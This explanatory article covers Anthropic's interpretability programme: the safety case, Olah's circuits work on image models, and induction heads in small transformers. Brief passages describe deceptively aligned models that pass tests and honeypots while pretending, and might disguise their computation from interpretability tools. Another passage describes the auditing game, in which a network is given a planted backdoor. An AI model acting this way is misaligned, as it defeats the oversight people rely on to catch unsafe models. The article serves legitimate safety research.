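# Anthropic's bet on interpretability, from circuits research to attribution graphs

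## What was Anthropic's bet on interpretability?

Anthropic is an American AI company, founded in 2021, that makes the Claude language models. Since its first year it has invested heavily in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. Its reasoning is that developers judge a model mainly by its behaviour in tests, but a model with bad aims could also behave well in them, for instance because it can distinguish tests from real use. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a model, so someone has to examine its internals.

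Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) calls mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet". The company was trying to reverse engineer neural networks, which meant explaining a network completely by splitting it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. The result would resemble a code review, in which a programmer reads through an unfamiliar program and either finds the dangerous section or vouches for the whole. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

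Such a review is hard because nobody wrote the program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms behind the abilities it produces. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) noted that makers and users of large models keep discovering abilities, some of them harmful, years after training.

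### The parts of a language model

A neural network calculates in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (numbers set during training) and passes on a new list. The smallest working part is the neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs a single number. In the simplest design, that number is zero whenever the sum is negative. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and position while processing an input. Activations change with every word, unlike weights, which stay the same for every input.

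Modern language models, including Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The embeddings then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's position to another's, so that the position of "she" can receive information about a name earlier in the sentence. An MLP layer contains the neurons and processes each position separately. After the last block, the model computes a score for every token that could come next.

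What connects the layers is the residual stream, a running total at each token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output back in. If x₀ is the embedding, a₁ and m₁ the outputs of the first attention and MLP layers, and a₂ and m₂ those of the next pair, then after two blocks the stream holds

x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever an early layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues give its size as hundreds of numbers per position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It is crowded because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have already written to the stream as it has numbers.

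A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to a property of the input or output. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections through which they produce a behaviour. In an image model, for example, features for a snout, fur and eyes in one layer may feed a feature for a dog's head in the next. Those features and the weights between them form a small circuit.

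Interpretability researchers often use three tools for working with directions, and simple arithmetic shows how they differ. In an invented example, an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "this text is in French".

- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one chosen property. A linear probe learns the direction from labelled examples and then computes a score, here 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Above some threshold it reports French.
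- Steering means adding or removing a direction to change what the model does. Adding the French direction twice gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises the score to 4.6, and the researcher watches whether the model starts writing French.
- Ablation means switching a part off to see what changes. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose score is zero. To ablate a whole neuron or attention head, researchers can set its output to zero.

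A probe on its own shows only a correlation. Chris Olah, who leads much of this research at Anthropic, warned of this with the example of a dog's head. In a layer that has features for snouts, fur and eyes but not yet for heads, a probe for dog heads will still succeed, because those features together predict a head very well. The researcher would then wrongly report that the layer contains a dog-head detector. Steering and ablation test for causes, though Sharkey and colleagues caution that such edits can push a model into states that never arose in training, where it may behave oddly.

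Probes also find only what somebody thought to look for, a limit that matters for safety. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this concept-first approach with reverse engineering, in which researchers start from the network's parts and work out what each one does. The three steps are to decompose the network, describe the parts, and check the descriptions. Neurons are obvious candidates for the parts, but they work poorly because many respond to several unrelated things. The probable cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Attention heads and whole layers don't separate functions any more cleanly.

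### Three claims of rising strength

Arguments about the bet easily run together three claims, each stronger than the last:

1. Decomposition: people can split a network into parts that they understand.
2. Usefulness: doing so helps them find real problems in models.
3. Reliability: doing so finds most of a model's problems, and does so dependably.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test a decomposition by checking its predictions. If a feature really stands for French, removing it should damage the model's French and little else. Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have too often treated such descriptions as conclusions rather than hypotheses, and that some convincing ones later proved false. Showing that the tools are useful requires a case in which they revealed a problem, and preferably a comparison with simpler methods, since a tool that finds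 only what the model's written answers already reveal adds little. No number of successes can show that the tools are reliable, because that requires knowing how many problems there were to find, and nobody knows that for an ordinary model.

One claim could also hold without the other. A probe might detect that a model is lying even if researchers understand little else about the network, so interpretability could be useful without much decomposition. And a complete account of how a model adds two numbers might never help anyone detect a problem.

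### Olah's case for safety through understanding

The fullest early statement of how interpretability would make AI safe is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a second-hand account by Evan Hubinger (2019). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Olah then led an interpretability group at OpenAI, and Hubinger warned readers that the wording was an interpretation of Olah's opinions. Hubinger listed four routes to safety, in Olah's order of importance.

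The most important was auditing. Developers would examine a model with every tool they had before releasing it. If it had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they would throw it away and train another. To measure progress, Olah's group played an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague must work out the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Since the first player knows the right answer, repeated games yield a success rate, which is the kind of number needed to support the reliability claim, at least for planted flaws.

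The next benefit would be deliberate design. Engineers who understood why their models worked could improve them on purpose instead of by trial and error, and would start to be alarmed by what they still did not understand. Olah compared this to building bridges. Someone who has only seen wood piled across a stream does not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but after seeing one proper structural analysis will notice when it is missing. Olah also hoped to use the tools during training to reward a model for reaching the right answer for the right reasons, much as a teacher asks pupils to show their work. Olah and co-authors had themselves warned that this kind of training may produce a model that merely looks good through the tool.

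The last route was "microscope AI", in which developers would train a model to predict but not to act, then study its internals to find out what it had learned about the world. Olah doubted that this could compete with AI that acts, and he put more weight on the other three routes.

The case for auditing held only as long as the model was not actively deceiving the interpretability tools. By 2023 Anthropic wanted to use the tools in a situation very close to the one this condition excluded. If its training methods succeeded, Anthropic expected its models to look safe even on very hard tests, including "honeypots", which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. Such results would be equally consistent with safety having turned out to be easy and with the model being deceptively aligned, meaning that it was only pretending to be aligned. Anthropic thought that other approaches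 could hardly ever tell these possibilities apart, and that doing so with interpretability was "merely very difficult". To fool a tool that reads activations, a model would have to disguise the computation it was running, which is presumably harder than fooling an examiner but not obviously impossible.

According to Hubinger, Olah expected interpretability to work on large models and compared it to running a compiler backwards, turning a network into code that people could read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah expected very simple models to be transparent and somewhat larger ones to be muddled, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need. Stronger models would form crisper concepts and become easier to read until around human level, when their concepts would stay crisp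 but become alien. On this forecast, the tools would be useful until roughly the arrival of AGI and perhaps not far beyond, although Hubinger suspected that people with AI assistance could keep up for longer.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), written after the move to Anthropic, set a more ambitious target. For safety, one would like to be able to say that a model will never lie, or never manipulate its users. Machine learning is normally concerned with average performance on familiar data, but a claim like this has to hold in the worst case, on inputs nobody has tried. Testing cannot establish that, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of only ten tokens. But a model has a finite set of features, and a complete list of them would in a sense cover everything the model can do. Researchers could go through the whole list looking for dangerous features.

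Finding a deception feature in the list of a model's features would not show that the model deceives its users, because any model that can follow a detective story has to represent lying. The useful claim would be about circuits, for example that no deception feature takes part in producing the model's answers to its users. Establishing that would require knowing how the features connect and having a complete list of them, since a missing feature could be a deception feature that helps produce those answers.

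Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, gave it a significant chance of failing, and named two obstacles, superposition and scale. The main hope for handling scale was that features come in families. For instance, language models seem to have neurons for "word X in language Y", and someone who understands that pattern doesn't need to study each case. Olah somewhat reluctantly accepted the fallback of having AI systems do the interpreting. If people rely on AI to audit AI, they need a reason to trust the auditor, and the audit may fail in the same situations as the other safeguards.

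Even successful interpretability research would have a downside, because understanding models better helps people build stronger ones. Olah conceded in 2019 that interpretability would probably speed up AI progress, but argued that the speed-up would be large only if design based on understanding beat automated trial and error. In that case, the whole field would shift towards understanding its systems, which Olah thought would justify the faster progress.

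### One bet in a portfolio

Interpretability was one part of Anthropic's safety plan. The company described a portfolio of approaches, designed to account for uncertainty about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and raise the alarm. In intermediate scenarios, a large scientific effort would succeed. Anthropic called interpretability its best bet only in the harder intermediate scenarios.

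The same document lists five other lines of research, and Anthropic rated two of them just as highly. It thought that scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI, might be the most promising way to train safe systems beyond human level. It thought that process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for sound steps instead of good results, might be the most promising way to train safe systems up to and somewhat past that level. The remaining lines were research on how models generalise from their training, deliberate creation of dangerous traits in small models for study, and work on effects on society. Anthropic still works on more than interpretability. According to its *Alignment* page, its Alignment team works on training methods, evaluation and oversight.

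Interpretability took priority as a check on Anthropic's other safety methods. Those methods were supposed to produce a model that seemed safe, and interpretability was supposed to show whether it was. Nothing else in the portfolio could do that, which explains why the company would spend heavily on a project it openly acknowledged might fail.

Anthropic called reverse engineering a very difficult problem, described its research plans in general as short-term bets, and promised to change direction if other work looked more promising. The interpretability team has since largely done so. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team's main aim had historically been to understand models fully by decomposing them, but that over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

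In 2023 there were a few results to suggest that the problem was tractable at all. Anthropic's researchers had traced part of how small language models work and had found a mechanism that seemed to drive much of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. They had also made some progress on understanding how networks memorise. Before the company existed, they had found circuits in image models that they could understand, and that result had persuaded several of them to work on the problem.

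## What did the circuits work at OpenAI find in image models?

That result came mainly from InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers trained to sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection. It has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one at a time. Olah worked on such networks for four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. There, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced Lucid in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Lucid is a free software library for making pictures of what a network's parts respond to.

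Olah then moved to OpenAI and led its interpretability group, the Clarity team. From March 2020 the team published a series of short articles, the Circuits thread, in *Distill*, an online journal that Olah had helped to found. In the opening essay, *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims:

1. Features, which are often single neurons, are the basic units of neural networks, and people can understand them.
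2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. The team called this universality.

The OpenAI researchers presented their claims as speculative. They modeled them on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which was badly wrong. Many other researchers doubted even the claim about features. Some suspected that image networks respond mainly to texture and that their colleagues had misinterpreted the neurons that seemed meaningful.

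### Finding out what a neuron responds to

One way to study a neuron is to run many photographs through the network and collect those that activate it most. But the photographs in such a collection can share several properties. For one neuron that the team studied, many of the top photographs showed clocks, and it would have been easy to call it a clock detector when it was responding to curves. Feature visualisation, the subject of *Feature Visualization* (2017), creates an image from scratch instead:

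1. Feed the network an image of random noise and record the neuron's activation.
2. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect that activation.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it.
4. Repeat until the neuron responds very strongly.

Without constraints, the result often still looks like noise. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* lists common remedies, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step, or penalising large differences between neighbouring pixels. When Google's researchers applied the method to InceptionV1, they saw edges in the early layers, then textures, patterns and finally parts of objects, according to Google Research's announcement of *Feature Visualization* (2017).

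Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the neuron's activation, so the picture, unlike a collection of photographs, is evidence of what causes the neuron to activate. But it shows only what activates the neuron most strongly, and the neuron could also respond weakly to something quite different. In the 2023 talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared these pictures to variable names in a computer program. A picture of a car is a more helpful label than "4c:447", but it doesn't establish what the neuron does.

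### Reading the weights of a car detector

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron takes its input from a small window of the image, and the network applies the same neuron at every position. The connection between an earlier neuron and a later one is therefore a grid of weights, one for each position in the window. If the weight at a position is positive, the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires there, and if the weight is negative, it inhibits it. A researcher can interpret the grid only once they know what both neurons detect.

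One neuron in the middle layers detects cars. It receives input from earlier neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and it responds when the windows are at the top of its view and the wheels are at the bottom. Weights could produce this response as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose windows add 2 at the top but subtract 1 at the bottom, wheels do the reverse, and a car body adds 1 anywhere. The neuron then subtracts 3 from the total and outputs zero if the result is negative.

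| Image | Windows | Wheels | Body | Total minus 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | +2 | +2 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Car upside down | −1 | −1 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Bicycle | 0 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The weights amount to a short definition of a car. The definition is accurate only if its parts are labeled correctly, so a careful researcher must also check how the network builds its wheel detector, then trace each earlier layer back to the pixels. Olah conceded that this is a lot of work. The advantage is that other people can prove such an account wrong. Olah and colleagues pointed out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights.

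Some circuits were more elaborate than the team expected. ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. Over three layers the two pathways inhibit each other, and the network then merges them into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. A much cruder detector could have worked, such as a neuron that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

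The team also found neurons that respond when one side of the image patch they cover has fine detail and the other side is smooth. These high-low frequency detectors seem to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah had never heard anyone predict them, so nobody would have trained a probe to find them.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The team's most thorough study covered ten neurons in an early layer. Curves were a good test case because almost everyone agreed that networks detect edges, while many doubted that they detect ears or faces, and curves fall somewhere in between. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, argued that each neuron responds to curves of one orientation and has no important second function. They offered several kinds of evidence:

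- Feature visualisation always produced curves, even when the team rewarded it for producing varied images.
- Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Clear curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way fell into different ranges of one neuron's activation.
- When the team rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation took over.
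- Simple drawings of curves pushed activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and colour made little difference.

This evidence is strongest for large activations. The neuron that Cammarata studied by hand fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that produced weak responses had no obvious curve. When the team weighted responses by their size, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise, partly because visualisations of what had activated the neuron showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on correcting the human labels with pictures made from the network being tested.

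Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift a detector's activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons left two large gaps in the range of orientations. Other neurons, which respond to two orientations at once, helped fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding features spread across neurons, to find more curve detectors that filled gaps. Studying single neurons had missed these features, even in the best-studied part of the network.

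### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The team tested its understanding most strictly by building a curve detector itself. InceptionV1 builds lines from edges, simple curve detectors from lines, and full curve detectors from both. Where a simple detector connects to a full one of the same orientation, the positive weights are arranged in a curve, so the full detector fires when the simple one has found a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation, so someone who understands one of the ten circuits understands most of the other nine.

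For *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, Olah wrote the weights of an artificial version of the circuit by hand, and Cammarata developed it further. When the team showed both versions drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, the handmade neurons responded much like the trained ones. The handmade neurons handled varied colours and textures less well. The circuit had about 50,000 parameters and was the largest that anyone on the team had carefully understood. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah also said that researchers could replace part of a trained network with a handwritten version like this one.

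This is good evidence that the team had found an algorithm that detects curves, and few interpretability results of the time met that standard. It is weaker evidence that the trained neurons do nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the original circuit had many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Someone who wants to know how the network detects curves can mostly ignore these weights, but an auditor looking for a hidden flaw would have to account for them.

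### Neurons for Spider-Man and mental health

In March 2021, Goh and colleagues applied the approach to CLIP, a newer kind of model that OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reported neurons in CLIP that respond to one subject in several forms. The best-known example fires for photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and for an image of the word "spider". Neuroscientists had reported similar cells in people, including one that responded to the actress Halle Berry's face and to her name.

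Some neurons were very abstract. One, which Olah called the mental health neuron, responded to anxious faces, the names of psychiatric medicines and the word "depression". About 5% of the model's last layer dealt with geography, which Olah would never have guessed. CLIP also had a neuron for almost every characteristic that US discrimination law protects, including pregnancy and disability. These neurons don't prove that CLIP discriminates against anyone, but Olah argued in the interview that they gave researchers a longer list of biases to test for.

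CLIP's sensitivity to writing also made it easy to fool. When the researchers stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. The test forced CLIP to choose a single label, and better-worded labels reduced the error, so the model may well have detected both the apple and the note. This is an early example of interpretability pointing to a real weakness, although people could have found it without looking inside the model.

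The evidence about CLIP was also weaker than the evidence about curves. The researchers relied largely on visualisations and example images, and they did not rebuild any of these neurons from their weights. They also found no neuron for some things that CLIP can often recognise, such as San Francisco in a photograph.

### Where the method stalled

The most serious obstacle was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Visualisations of it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, but no feature that they share. Such neurons quickly make circuits unreadable, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single grid of weights stands for 25 possible connections that a researcher cannot tell apart.

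In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate neuron for cars. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was saving neurons by superposition, since it had formed a clean car detector before mixing it with something else. They hoped to "unfold" such networks into pure features but did not yet know how. By 2023, Olah thought the value of this research for safety would largely depend on solving this problem.

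The work also took a lot of labour. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months on them, and these were only ten neurons out of roughly 10,000. They answered the worry that a whole network would take too long by saying that they had understood the basics at first glance, as was usual with other families of neurons. That reassures someone who wants a rough map of a network much more than someone who has to vouch for it. The largest language models of 2021 had hundreds of billions of parameters, over a million times as many as the curve circuit. Olah counted on recurring patterns to shorten the work, and also hoped that society would pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough.

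Researchers have since automated part of the search for circuits. Andrade (2025) describes an algorithm that scores the connections in AlexNet, an older image model, by how much they contribute to recognising a category, then removes the lowest-scoring ones. Researchers still have to work out what the remaining connections compute.

How far findings carry over from one model to another also affects how much work interpretability takes, because a team that has to start again with every new model will never catch up. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image models (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet), and some of the same simple features in models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal. A proper test would have to show that the features are the same, not merely correlated like a fur detector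 and a detector for dogs' bodies, and that the weights between them match too. The team planned a third article on curves that would compare models, but it never appeared in the thread.

In the 2021 interview, Olah was more confident and said that different networks learn even the same connections, but added that the resemblance fades in later layers, where a model trained on places has neurons for the angle of a building and none for dogs. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found neurons somewhat like CLIP's in a very different model, and showed that changing their activations could remove concepts from the model's image captions. Still, the best evidence for universality concerns edges and curves, while the features that matter most for safety, such as those for deception, are presumably abstract.

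Olah led the Clarity team until December 2020, then left with several colleagues to help start Anthropic. There they applied the circuits approach to transformers, whose attention heads and residual stream have no close counterpart in InceptionV1. According to Olah, superposition is also much more common in transformers than in image models.

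## What could be read from the weights of small language models?

At Anthropic, Olah's group started with transformers far simpler than the ones people used. GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had 96 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), by Elhage and colleagues, studied models with at most two layers, which contained attention heads but no MLPs. The researchers left out MLPs because they had made much less progress in understanding them. Without MLPs, the researchers could work out much of what a model does by multiplying its weights together.

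### Where a head looks and what it copies

Each attention head has four matrices of weights, Q, K, V and O. Q and K determine which positions the head takes information from. At every position, Q turns the numbers in the residual stream into a shorter list, the query, and K turns them into another, the key. The model multiplies the query at the current position by the key at an earlier one, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score. A function called softmax converts the scores for all positions into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. A head "attends to" a position when that position's attention weight is large.

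The V and O matrices determine what information the head moves. V reads from the residual stream at the position the head attends to, and O writes the result into the stream at the current position.

Researchers can study these two halves separately, and can express both in terms of tokens. They need two more matrices: E, which turns a token into its embedding, and U, which turns the final stream into a score for every possible next token. Multiplying everything out gives two large tables for each head in the first layer:

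- The QK circuit, EᵀQᵀKE, has an entry for every pair of tokens, which shows how strongly the head attends from one to the other.
- The OV circuit, UOVE, shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

### Lookup tables in the smallest models

In a model with no layers, the only path from input to output is the embedding followed by the unembedding (UE). The model has access only to the current token, so the most it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

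A one-layer model adds a path through each head. If tᵢ stands for the token at position i, and aᵢⱼ for the weight with which a head attends from i to j, the scores for the next token are

UEtᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ UOVEtⱼ

The sum runs over all heads, each with its own a, O and V, and over all positions j up to i. Each term is a complete path from a token to the output. The head terms link an earlier token, the current token and the next token, a triple that Elhage and colleagues called a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", for example, a head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the score of "mind".

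The tables also revealed mistakes. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and neither circuit contains all three tokens. The researchers found such errors often. The errors are trivial, and nobody measured how much they hurt the model's performance, but they show that weights can explain mistakes that look baffling from the model's outputs alone.

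Most heads in the one-layer model mainly copied, raising the score of whatever token they attended to. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to count these heads. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue corresponds roughly to a group of tokens that raise their own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying, though the researchers warned that a matrix can pass the test and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

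With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so people read only the largest entries. A single entry also doesn't determine a prediction, because softmax makes all the earlier tokens compete for attention. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, because the algorithm was no longer mysterious but contained far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

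### An induction head worked by hand

With a second layer, heads can use what earlier heads wrote into the residual stream. The two-layer model the researchers examined used this mainly for a two-head circuit that continues repeated sequences. They called the second head an induction head.

Suppose the text so far is A B C A, and the model must predict the next token. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the earlier token's identity to the later position. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from the copied identities. The scores below are invented, with 5 for a match and 0 otherwise.

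| Position | Token | Note from the previous-token head | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | previous token was A | 5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | C | previous token was B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | previous token was C | 0 | 0.007 |

Nearly all the attention falls on position 2, which holds B, the token that followed A last time. The OV circuit then copies B. If full attention adds 4 to a token's score, B gains about 3.9, while A and C each gain less than 0.1, so the model predicts B.

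A single layer cannot easily do this, because a head's score for a position depends only on the token there and the current token, while the rule also depends on the token before that position. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to do it.

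The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues therefore tested the heads on sequences of random tokens repeated several times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with this rule, because when the researchers multiplied the previous-token head's OV matrix by the induction head's QK matrix, the product had mostly positive eigenvalues, as it should if the two heads together match each token with itself.

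They later corrected one part of the account, though the basic mechanism still held. A bug in their software had hidden some of the connections between heads, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The team had used eigenvalues in place of a list of features, which it could not yet obtain. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah described the same circuits in terms of features. If X is a feature for some property, prev(X) means that the previous token had it, and say(X) pushes the model to produce it. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X). An induction head matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key, and its OV circuit turns X into say(X). The eigenvalue test had worked in small models because their embeddings serve as simple features for tokens, and the rows of U serve as the matching say(X) features. Olah's note was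 informal and reported no new experiments, but it extends the idea to models whose features are not single tokens. In those models, explaining why a head attends to one place became a separate research problem.

### A sudden change early in training

Two-layer models without MLPs are of little practical interest, so the next question was whether induction heads matter in real models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 models, including small ones with one to six layers and six full-scale ones with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The hypothesis was that induction heads, or looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, carry out most in-context learning in models of any size.

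The team measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct token was about 50% higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. The jump came after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training and left a visible bump in the training curve. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed neither the jump nor induction heads.

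Two things that happen together may share a cause, so the researchers also intervened. They altered the architecture to let each head mix the previous token's key into the current one, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than they had without the change. The researchers also switched off heads one at a time in small models and found that, in those without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

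For the full-scale models the team had no such ablations, which get expensive quickly as models grow. It relied instead on timing, on similarity to the small models and on examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences like any induction head but also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

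| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The alternative they found most convincing was that larger models form other kinds of cooperating heads at the same moment, and that those heads account for more of the in-context learning. Their results gave another reason for caution, because after the jump a tiny two-layer model and the largest model had nearly the same in-context learning score. Large models are much better at picking up a task from a few examples, so the score probably missed part of that ability.

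### What later studies confirmed and corrected

The mechanism has held up well. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described repeating the work on two-layer attention-only models and replacing each head's attention with an idealised rule. For the previous-token head, the rule recovered 99% of the performance that the model lost without the head. For the induction head, a simple match-and-copy rule recovered about 65%, and allowing it to match two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%. Even in a model this small, about a quarter of the induction head's contribution remained unexplained.

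Induction heads are also common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports them in all eight small open models it covers. Removing the strongest one clearly reduced copying in three of the models but had little effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when every induction head was removed from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, their predictions on artificial sequences fell to chance.

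The claim that induction heads do most in-context learning has held up less well. In-context learning often means few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) described heads whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. When they removed induction heads but spared the strongest function-vector heads, models with over a billion parameters lost about as little few-shot accuracy as when they removed heads at random. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy.

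Yin and Steinhardt attributed most of the conflict between their results and the 2022 paper's to how that paper measured in-context learning. It used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which mainly reflects copying. In medium-sized and larger models, this difference depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads. Earlier ablations had also removed some heads that act as both types. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training, so Yin and Steinhardt speculated that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

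Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, challenged that idea by training a billion-parameter model with no reward for copying. They excluded from the training objective every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total. The model became much worse at repeating random sequences and never showed the sudden change. Yet on 34 tasks that require more than copying, it scored 19.5% on average, against 20.6% for an ordinary model. When the right answer was also kept out of the examples, it scored 22.1% against 15.1%. These scores are low, the main comparison used only one training run for each model, and the model trained without copying still had a few weaker induction heads. Still, the results suggest that the sudden change marks the arrival of copying rather than of in-context learning in general.

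In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads copy token by token while others, largely a separate set, copy the meaning of a whole word. When they disabled 32 of the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, and asked it to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead. Disabling the meaning-copying heads impaired translation and synonym matching. Olsson and colleagues were right that induction-like heads help with translation, but a single mechanism that grows more abstract with scale is too simple an explanation.

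The team had therefore found a real circuit and largely explained it, but overestimated how much of a large model's behaviour it accounts for.

### Why the method stopped at the MLP layers

Attention heads also hold only about a third of the weights in each block of a standard transformer. If the residual stream has d numbers per position, the Q, K, V and O matrices of one layer contain about 4d² weights in total. The MLP layer has 4d neurons, each with d input weights and d output weights, which makes 8d². Elhage and colleagues expected to understand even less than a third of each block without understanding the MLPs, because many heads use the MLPs' output.

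The sum over paths does not work for neurons. Suppose one path adds 2 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 3. The total is −1, so a neuron of the simplest kind outputs zero. Separately, the first path would have produced an output of 2 and the second zero, which add up to 2 instead of the actual zero. Researchers can still calculate which tokens and heads push a neuron up or down and how it affects later layers, much as the Clarity team did with the car detector, but that helps only if they can say what the neuron stands for.

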